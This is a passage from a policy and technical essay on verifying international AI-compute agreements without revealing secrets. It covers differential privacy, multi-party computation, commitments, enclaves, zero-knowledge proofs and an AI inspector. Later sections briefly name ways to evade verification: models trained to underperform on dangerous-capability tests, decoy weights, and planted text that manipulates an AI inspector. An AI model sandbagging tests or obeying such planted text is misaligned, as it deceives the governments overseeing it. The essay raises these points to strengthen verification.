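A late figure also reassures a rival less, because the rival has to add whatever the state could have built since. Suppose the rival thinks the state could add at most 200,000 H100-equivalents a quarter. If the state reports a total of 1,000,000, the rival has to allow for up to 1,200,000 today if the figure is three months old, and up to 1,800,000 if it is a year old. A nervous rival would probably accept a delay of at most about a quarter for chip totals. The state should fix the delay in advance,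 or readers will wonder why a particular figure is late.

### Adding noise

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, adds random noise to a figure and puts a calculable limit on what the result reveals about any one contributor. The US Census Bureau used a version of it for the 2020 census. A method of publishing meets the definition if, for any two sets of data that differ in one contributor, and for any set of possible results *S*,

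Pr(result in *S* with the contributor) ≤ e^ε × Pr(result in *S* without it),

and the same is true with the two sides exchanged. The publisher chooses the number ε (epsilon), and a smaller ε gives stronger protection.

The definition limits the same kind of ratio as the factor of four in the worked example. At an ε of 1, no published figure can be more than 2.7 times as likely with a site as without it. A rival that thought there was a 20% chance a given building was full of chips could raise its estimate to about 40% at most.

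The usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, in which small errors are the most likely and large ones become steadily rarer. Its spread depends on

scale = largest single contribution / ε.

The average error equals the scale, and the standard deviation, a common measure of typical error, is about 1.4 times the scale. In a count of ten million people, each person changes the result by one, so at an ε of 1 the typical error is between one and two people, which is too small to notice.

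Now suppose a country has 1,000,000 H100-equivalents and a single site can hold 400,000 of them:

| ε | Largest ratio, with and without the site | Typical error in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 5,700,000 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 566,000 |
| 5 | 148 | 113,000 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 57,000 |

At an ε of 1, the published total is useless because it would be wrong by more than 500,000 chips in 29% of cases and negative in 4%. At an ε of 10, the total is fairly accurate, but the noise hardly protects the site.

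No other choice of ε solves the problem, because the noise has to be large enough to hide the biggest contributor. If that contributor holds 40% of the total, the noise also hides much of the total. Noise suits a country whose chips are spread over many sites. If no Chinese site could hold more than 150,000 H100-equivalents, the typical error at an ε of 1 would be about 212,000, or 8% of ChinaTalk's estimate for the country. But the planned 800 MW campus in Inner Mongolia would require a higher cap, and noise that hides one site would not hide a company that owns ten. The state also cannot set the cap to match its largest site, because that would reveal the site's size.

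A state might accept less protection. Satellites will probably find a site with 400,000 chips anyway, so there may be little point in hiding that it exists. If the state only wants to keep a rival from estimating the site's size to within 50,000 chips, it can use 50,000 in the formula, and the typical error falls to about 71,000. Noise is then not obviously better than a range, which is easier to explain.

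Repeated releases weaken the protection, because their values of ε add up. Eight quarterly figures, each with an ε of 1, have a combined ε of 8, which allows a ratio of nearly 3,000. If the true total hardly changed over those two years, a rival could average the eight figures and reduce the typical error from 566,000 to 200,000. To keep the combined ε at 1, the state would have to use an ε of 1/8 for each release, which would raise each figure's typical error to about 4.5 million.

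A state could also use the noise to cover up a lie. If it had 1,600,000 chips, it could announce 1,000,000 and blame the noise if inspectors later found the rest. At an ε of 1, noise added honestly would put the announced figure at least that far below the truth about 11% of the time, so a rival could not prove that the state had lied.

The two governments could prevent this by choosing the noise together. Suppose the state picks a number from 0 to 999, say 412, and makes a cryptographic commitment that hides the number but prevents the state from changing it later. The rival then sends its own number, 893. The state adds the two, drops the thousand to get 305, and looks up 305 in an agreed table of noise values. The entry is about −198,000, so the state adds that to the true total and publishes 802,000. Neither side controls the result, and the rival can't subtract the noise because it never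 sees 412. The state would still have to prove that it followed the procedure, which it could do with a zero-knowledge proof. That would confirm only that the noise was generated correctly, so somebody would still have to check the chips.

### Adding up without showing the parts

Before a state can publish a total, someone has to collect the figures behind it. Laboratories don't want competitors to see their capacity, and a government office that holds the full list is an attractive target for spies. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their figures. Danish sugar-beet farmers used it in 2008 to trade production contracts without revealing their bids.

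Suppose laboratories A, B and C have 500,000, 300,000 and 200,000 H100-equivalents. They count in thousands and agree that their numbers start again from zero at 10,000, as a clock does at twelve. Each laboratory splits its figure into three parts, picking the first two at random and choosing the third so that the parts add up to the figure. It keeps one part and sends one to each of the others.

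| | Part held by A | Part held by B | Part held by C | Sum after dropping ten-thousands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's figure | 6,120 | 2,750 | 1,630 | 500 |
| B's figure | 3,480 | 9,015 | 7,805 | 300 |
| C's figure | 8,260 | 1,140 | 800 | 200 |
| Column total | 7,860 | 2,905 | 235 | 1,000 |

Each laboratory adds up the three parts it holds and announces only the column total. The column totals add up to 11,000, which becomes 1,000, so the three laboratories together have 1,000,000 H100-equivalents. B has seen one part of A's figure, 2,750, but can't learn anything about A's 500 from it because that part is a random number.

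The total itself still reveals something, because A can subtract its own 500,000 and learn that B and C have 500,000 between them. If B and C share their figures with each other, they can work out A's exactly. With only two parties, the method cannot protect a total, because each can subtract its own figure to get the other's. Two rival governments could use it for a narrower question, such as whether both are below an agreed limit.

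The laboratories could also round the total inside the calculation, so that it produces only "800,000 to 1,200,000" and nobody sees the exact figure. They could add the noise there as well. But the method doesn't prevent a laboratory from entering a false number, so auditors would have to check the inputs separately.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a related arrangement in which rival states run privacy-preserving computations in a data centre that both have verified. The data centre could add up confidential figures and release only the total, though both governments would have to trust the building and every machine in it. Harack and colleagues think states could verify rules for AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

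### One account of everything released

None of these methods protects a state that forgets what it has already published. Suppose a ministry announces in March that the country has 1,000,000 H100-equivalents. In June an industry association reports that private companies own 700,000 of them. In September a minister mentions that the government keeps its own chips in two identical data centres. If the numbers haven't changed much, each government site holds about 150,000. Each statement seemed harmless on its own, and each came from a different organisation.

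A state can prevent this by keeping one record of everything it releases. Each entry should give the exact wording, the level of precision, the recipients, the release date and the date the information describes. The record should also include permits, company filings and good outside estimates, because a rival will use those too. It should cover confidential disclosures as well, since recipients might compare what they were told. If the state publishes noisy figures, the record should keep a running total of ε.

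The same office should list the facts it most wants to protect, such as the size of each government site. Before approving a release, it would work out the lowest and highest values each protected fact could have, given everything in the account. After the June report, each government site could have held anything up to 300,000. The minister's remark would have narrowed that to a single number, so the office would have told the minister to leave out the word "identical". A sensible rule might be to refuse any release that brings the highest possible value below twice the lowest.

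The American warhead release offers a partial model. The U.S. government's *Declassification Determination* lists the three facts officials cleared for publication: yearly stockpile totals, yearly numbers of dismantled weapons, and the roughly 90% fall in non-strategic weapons. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the Energy and Defense Departments must both agree to declassify such information. In several rounds of review, officials asked the intelligence agencies a broad question, then narrower ones as the answers came back. An AI office could go further by giving the whole account to analysts who don't know the protected facts, to see how closely they can infer them.

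The office should keep entries about buildings in the account as long as the buildings stand, while entries about training methods matter less after a year or so. It should never delete an entry because somebody regrets the release, since rivals may still have the original, as with the Smyth Report.

The account would be worth stealing, because a list of protected facts shows a spy where to look. The office can limit the damage by leaving out the true values, because it doesn't need them to work out what others could infer.

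## Proving one statement while hiding the evidence

A state that publishes a range or a noisy figure still needs its rival to trust whoever calculated it. Cryptographers and chip designers have built tools that require less trust. These tools let a state show that an exact statement, such as "no training run exceeded 10²⁷ FLOP", is true while keeping most or all of the supporting records secret. Commitments take the fewest resources, sealed hardware takes more, and zero-knowledge proofs take by far the most.

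### Committing to a record

To make a commitment, a state takes a secret record, such as a log of everything its AI chips did in January, and runs it through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, typically 64 characters. The state gives the fingerprint to its rival and keeps the log. Changing one letter of the log would produce a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows how to write a second log with the same fingerprint. If the rival becomes suspicious in June, the state can hand over the log, and the rival can compute the fingerprint itself and check that it matches the one it was given.

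Until then the rival learns nothing about the contents, provided it can't guess them. Suppose the record contains only the size of the largest run, to two significant digits, somewhere between 10²⁴ and 10²⁸ FLOP. There are 360 possibilities, and a rival could hash them all in an instant and see which one matched. The state can prevent this by appending a long random number to the record before hashing it.

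The state can reveal individual entries without opening the whole log. It hashes each entry to produce a fingerprint, then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, and continues until a single fingerprint covers everything. To open one entry out of a million, it reveals that entry and about twenty fingerprints. The rival can therefore ask for entries at random. If a forbidden run made up 1% of the entries, 300 random picks would include at least one of its entries 95% of the time, although the rival would still have to recognise it.

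A commitment prevents a state from changing its records later, but the state could have committed to a false log. Some researchers therefore want to take the fingerprints directly from the hardware. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes tapping the network cables with dedicated devices and then checking random samples in rooms with no outside connection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes collecting evidence at the link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world, so that neither side has to trust the other's processors.

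Hashing takes little computation, but keeping the underlying data can take considerable storage. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a survey of proof overhead, describes a system that commits to intermediate results while it adapts a finished model to a new task, so that trusted hardware can rerun samples later. The system adds 11–36% to the work of training. For a model with 14 billion weights, it stores 179–304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples.

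### Testing a model inside sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, lets a machine examine a record without any person, including the rival, having to see it. The enclave is a sealed area of a chip that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't look inside. The chip can sign a statement, called an attestation, of exactly which program the enclave ran.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves to test a model when the developer won't reveal the weights and the auditor won't reveal the questions. An enclave can first compress the model and certify the result, then test the model, and later show users that the model answering them is the one it tested. The test itself works like this:

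1. The enclave starts a program that anyone can inspect, and creates a fresh encryption key. The chip signs a fingerprint of the program together with the key.
2. The developer and the auditor check the signature, which shows them that only this program can read what they encrypt with the key.
3. The developer sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted questions and marking code.
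4. The enclave runs the test and produces one overall result.
5. The chip signs a statement linking the result to fingerprints of the model and the test, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.

The rival receives a score and some fingerprints, while the weights, the questions and the model's individual answers stay hidden. The auditor also needs secrecy, for the same reasons a state shouldn't publish its test tasks.

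Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, and ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 on an ordinary graphics chip. At that speed, a million-token test would take over six days rather than an hour and a half. The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times as much as the graphics chip. Most of the difference arose because the enclave ran on general-purpose processors. The researchers expect newer graphics chips with built-in enclaves to reduce the overhead to perhaps a factor of five, but they note that such enclaves cannot yet span several chips, which the largest models require.

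The model had to be compressed to fit into the enclave, and it scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version. Such a drop would be a serious flaw in a test meant to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because a state could get a reassuring score just by compressing the model. The rival should insist on testing the full version.

The larger problem is that everyone has to trust the company that made the hardware, because every signature depends on its secret key. If that company is American, Beijing has to believe that Washington would never make it sign a false statement about an American model. A Chinese laboratory that loaded its weights into the same hardware would also have to trust that the hardware had no hidden way to read them. Washington would have the same doubts about Huawei's chips.

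If the test were run separately on hardware from several makers, each government could believe the signature from the maker it trusts. But the weights would then be in several enclaves, and a flaw in any one enclave could expose them. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing scans of finished chips with their published designs to look for hidden changes, but they list this as an unsolved research problem.

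### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics, so nobody has to trust a chip maker. Suppose a government wants to prove, without revealing the colouring, that it can colour a certain map with three colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. It swaps the colours at random, so that everything red might become blue, and makes a separate commitment to the colour of each region. The rival picks one border. The government opens the commitments for the regions on either side, and the rival sees two different colours. The rival learns nothing else, because the government swapped the colours first. They then repeat the procedure with a new swap and another border.

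If the government were lying, at least one border would have the same colour on both sides. On a map with ten borders, the rival would have at least a one in ten chance of picking such a border in each round. After 100 rounds, the government would have at most about a 1 in 38,000 chance of going undetected.

In the 1980s, cryptographers showed how to turn any claim that a computer can check quickly when given the evidence into a puzzle of this kind. Modern systems turn a computation into a long list of equations, and the prover shows that it knows numbers that satisfy them all. The rival can usually check the proof in seconds, but producing it is slow.

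### Proofs of training

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that proves a developer trained a model correctly on a particular dataset. The developer commits to the model and the dataset, and the proof reveals nothing more about them. Kaizen takes 882 seconds, about 15 minutes, to prove one training step of an image-recognition network with 10 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. At that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would take 2.8 years to prove.

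*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that proofs of training don't hide the training process, because anyone checking the proof has to know which procedure it covers. The data and weights stay secret, but the rival learns how the model was trained, which may be the algorithmic secret the state most wants to keep.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by proving what the finished model can do and leaving out how the developer trained it. The auditor chooses a way of scoring the model and an acceptable range of scores. The auditor chooses the test text only after the developer has committed to the weights, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit it. The developer then runs the model on the text and proves that the committed weights produced the score. The proof takes the same amount of work however many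 training steps the model took.

| Model | Time to commit | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen: image network, 10 million weights | 218 seconds | 882 seconds per training step | 0.13 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT: language models, 1.1–1.5 billion weights | 138–206 seconds | 41–59 seconds in total | Under half a second |
| zkLLMPoT: language model, 13 billion weights | Roughly half an hour | 131 seconds in total | Under half a second |

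The figures for zkLLMPoT are less well supported than those for Kaizen. Liang and colleagues timed the main operations separately on made-up numbers and added up the results, so they have not yet shown a complete proof for a real model. Each test covers only 512 tokens of text, roughly a page, whereas in a serious hacking test a model might work for hours with software tools. The auditor must also show the developer the test text and know the model's architecture. And the guarantee of secrecy assumes that the auditor follows the rules, which a state can't take for granted when the auditor works for its rival.

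### How far away frontier models are

Xia and colleagues measured several proof systems themselves. One system proves a step of fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts a finished model by training a small add-on. For a model with 7 billion weights and 2,048 tokens of text, the proof took 253 seconds, about 11,100 times as long as the step itself. For a model with 13 billion weights, it took 327 seconds and needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte chip has.

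Proving is slow partly because the equations use exact whole numbers, often 256 bits long, while AI chips get their speed from approximate 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic. The proof must also account for every intermediate value in the computation. For the model with 7 billion weights, the prover allocated about 2.9 terabytes of memory over one step, which was possible only because it handled the layers one at a time.

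For the state whose 100,000 chips needed 90 days for a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, proving the whole run would take about 2,700 years if proving took 11,100 times as long as training on the same chips. This is a crude extrapolation from fine-tuning, but even if it is a hundred times too high, the proof would still take about 27 years. Xia and colleagues suggest that developers commit to every step and prove only a random sample. Proving one step in 10,000 would take about 100 days, which is at least imaginable, but such a small sample would probably miss cheating confined to a few steps.

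Proofs that a given model produced a given answer are much closer to practical use. Most systems in the survey take between 0.02 and 0.9 seconds per token. The fastest figure, for a model with 31 billion weights, comes from a company's own blog and has not been peer reviewed.

Optimism about using zero-knowledge proofs to verify AI training has cooled a little. In their June 2026 paper, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang pointed out that laws based on training compute depend on companies' own reports because no technical way of checking training exists. By November, Xia and colleagues were citing the paper under a more cautious title, *Proposals and challenges for zero-knowledge verification of frontier AI training*.

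### Three statements a state might want to prove

**No run exceeded a certain size.** The state could commit to the size of every run and prove that each number is below 10²⁷ without revealing any of them. A proof about a few numbers is quick, unlike one about a neural network. It is harder to show that the numbers match what the chips did, and that the state didn't record one large run as ten small ones. Sampling the committed logs would help, but someone would have to see the samples. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* argues that the work of answering users naturally has a property that frontier training can't have, and proposes checking for it. A rival could then rule out frontier training at a data centre without learning what the data centre was doing.

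Sealed hardware is the best way to prove that a model failed a dangerous-capability test, because it hides the questions as well as the model. It can prove that the test ran as agreed, but not that the test would have revealed the capability. If the developer has trained the model to underperform, it will still fail the test on sealed hardware.

Marking that requires human judgement or a laboratory experiment creates a further obstacle. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove that no zero-knowledge method works for every check of this kind, even if both sides can spend far longer on the proof than the check takes. They give the example of a company that wants to prove that its secret drug molecule passes a toxicity test. A business partner can't ask a laboratory about the molecule without knowing what it is. A zero-knowledge proof becomes possible if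 the laboratory signs each of its answers. In a test of whether a model can help make a pathogen, the biologists who mark the model's answers would have to sign every mark. They would also see the answers, so both governments would have to trust them.

**The declared model is the one tested.** This is the easiest to prove, because the state can publish a fingerprint of the weights at the time of the test, and an enclave can later confirm that the model in use has the same fingerprint. But any update changes the fingerprint, so a laboratory that updates its model every week would need a new test every week. The same weights can also do more when the developer adds better tools, which the fingerprint doesn't cover. The declared model might also be a decoy, and a proof that it ran would still be valid. Xia and colleagues cite an attack in which a developer keeps a large model's design and number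 of weights but chooses weights that make it no more capable than a much smaller model.

### An AI inspector with a one-word report

All these methods need a precise question, but a rival may want to ask something vaguer, such as whether a laboratory is trying to automate its own research. The evidence might be spread across thousands of messages, experiment logs and pieces of code. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggested that an AI system could read such material and report only whether the state was complying.

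Nobody has built this kind of AI inspector, but existing tools suggest how it might work. The two governments would agree on a model and its instructions, and each would keep a fingerprint of both. They would load the model onto sealed hardware in a jointly guarded data centre. The inspected state would supply its records, and the two sides would check these against earlier commitments. The model would output one word, "complies" or "violates". The guards would then wipe the machine, whereas a human inspector remembers what he has seen and may tell his own intelligence service, as Saddam Hussein had reason to fear.

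The missile sensor of the 1987 treaty is a partial precedent for an AI inspector. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains that the sensor measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. But any trained expert could check a neutron reading against an objective standard, and Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no comparable measurement. An AI inspector's verdict would be a judgement, and neither government could fully explain how the model reached it. The inspected state might hide text in its records that manipulates the inspector, and whoever trained the inspector might have taught it to ignore certain violations.

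The risk of at least one honest mistake would also grow with each inspection. If the inspector wrongly reported a violation in 2% of inspections, a state inspected monthly would have a 38% chance of at least one false alarm within two years. The accused state could clear itself only by showing the records that the system was meant to protect.

Even a yes-or-no answer can reveal a lot about a program. If a state proves every month that its AI lacks dangerous hacking ability, then fails to prove it in August, the rival knows to within a month when the program reached that level. A rival that could choose new questions each time would learn far more, because ten yes-or-no answers can narrow a range of possible values to about a thousandth of its width. The two governments should therefore agree in advance on the questions, their number and the dates.

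### Systems that nobody declared

Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that declared uses of compute follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. Cryptography helps mainly with the first task, so a rival that received flawless proofs about ten data centres would still not know whether there was an undeclared eleventh.

The rival described earlier put the chance of a racing program at 20% and would attack at anything above 15%. Suppose a restrained state can always provide the proof, while a racing state can do so only if it has hidden its real work elsewhere. If a racing state would succeed in hiding its work half the time, the proof lowers the rival's estimate to 11%, and the rival holds off. If it would succeed 80% of the time, the estimate falls only to about 17%, and the rival attacks. A better search for hidden sites can make the proof more informative,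 which better mathematics can't do.

The evidence about such searches is limited. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents for a detectable site rests on a single analysis, and that researchers have not studied deliberate concealment closely enough.

Trusted hardware also cannot show that the data a state supplies is accurate or complete. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that fetches a weather report. The hardware can show that the report came from a particular website, but not that it is raining. An enclave can likewise confirm that it read a ministry's chip register without showing that the register is complete.

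### Whether such tools can end the trade-off

*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that if the United States and China agreed on a treaty, each could verify the other's compliance without giving up its own secrets. Harack cites a demonstration by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined, in which the organisations could all inspect the same code and then run it on one another's private data. He thinks existing sealed hardware is probably good enough for commercial models, but it was not designed to withstand a great power. For state secrets, he wants to combine commitments with the jointly verified data centre that he and his colleagues had proposed.

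Daley doubts that better tools will solve the problem. He thinks it is still conjecture that monitors could obtain proof of compliance without revealing other secrets when the other side is a capable state. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks, but only in six limited tasks. He also expects a vicious circle in which states restrict access because they fear spying, opponents of the agreement demand more access because doubts remain, and those demands renew the fear.

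A government can't determine mathematically how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that neither number came from a seismologist. The treaty they signed that year didn't ban underground tests, the only kind that needed inspections.

Harack argues convincingly that, for declared computations, a state could prove more while revealing less. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, tools for doing this raise the maximum openness a state can safely accept. They do much less to lower the minimum openness its rival needs, because the rival still has to look for hidden sites, and that search may reach places that hold other secrets. Baker and colleagues add that even a perfectly verified rule might not make anyone safer, since a model can stay under a compute limit and still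 be dangerous.

A state can start with commitments before this dispute ends. If it hashes its chip logs from January 2027 and gives its rival the fingerprints, it can later show that it has not altered the logs, even if good proof systems don't arrive until 2030. If it waits until then, the rival won't be able to tell whether the state wrote the 2027 logs in 2027 or made them up afterwards.
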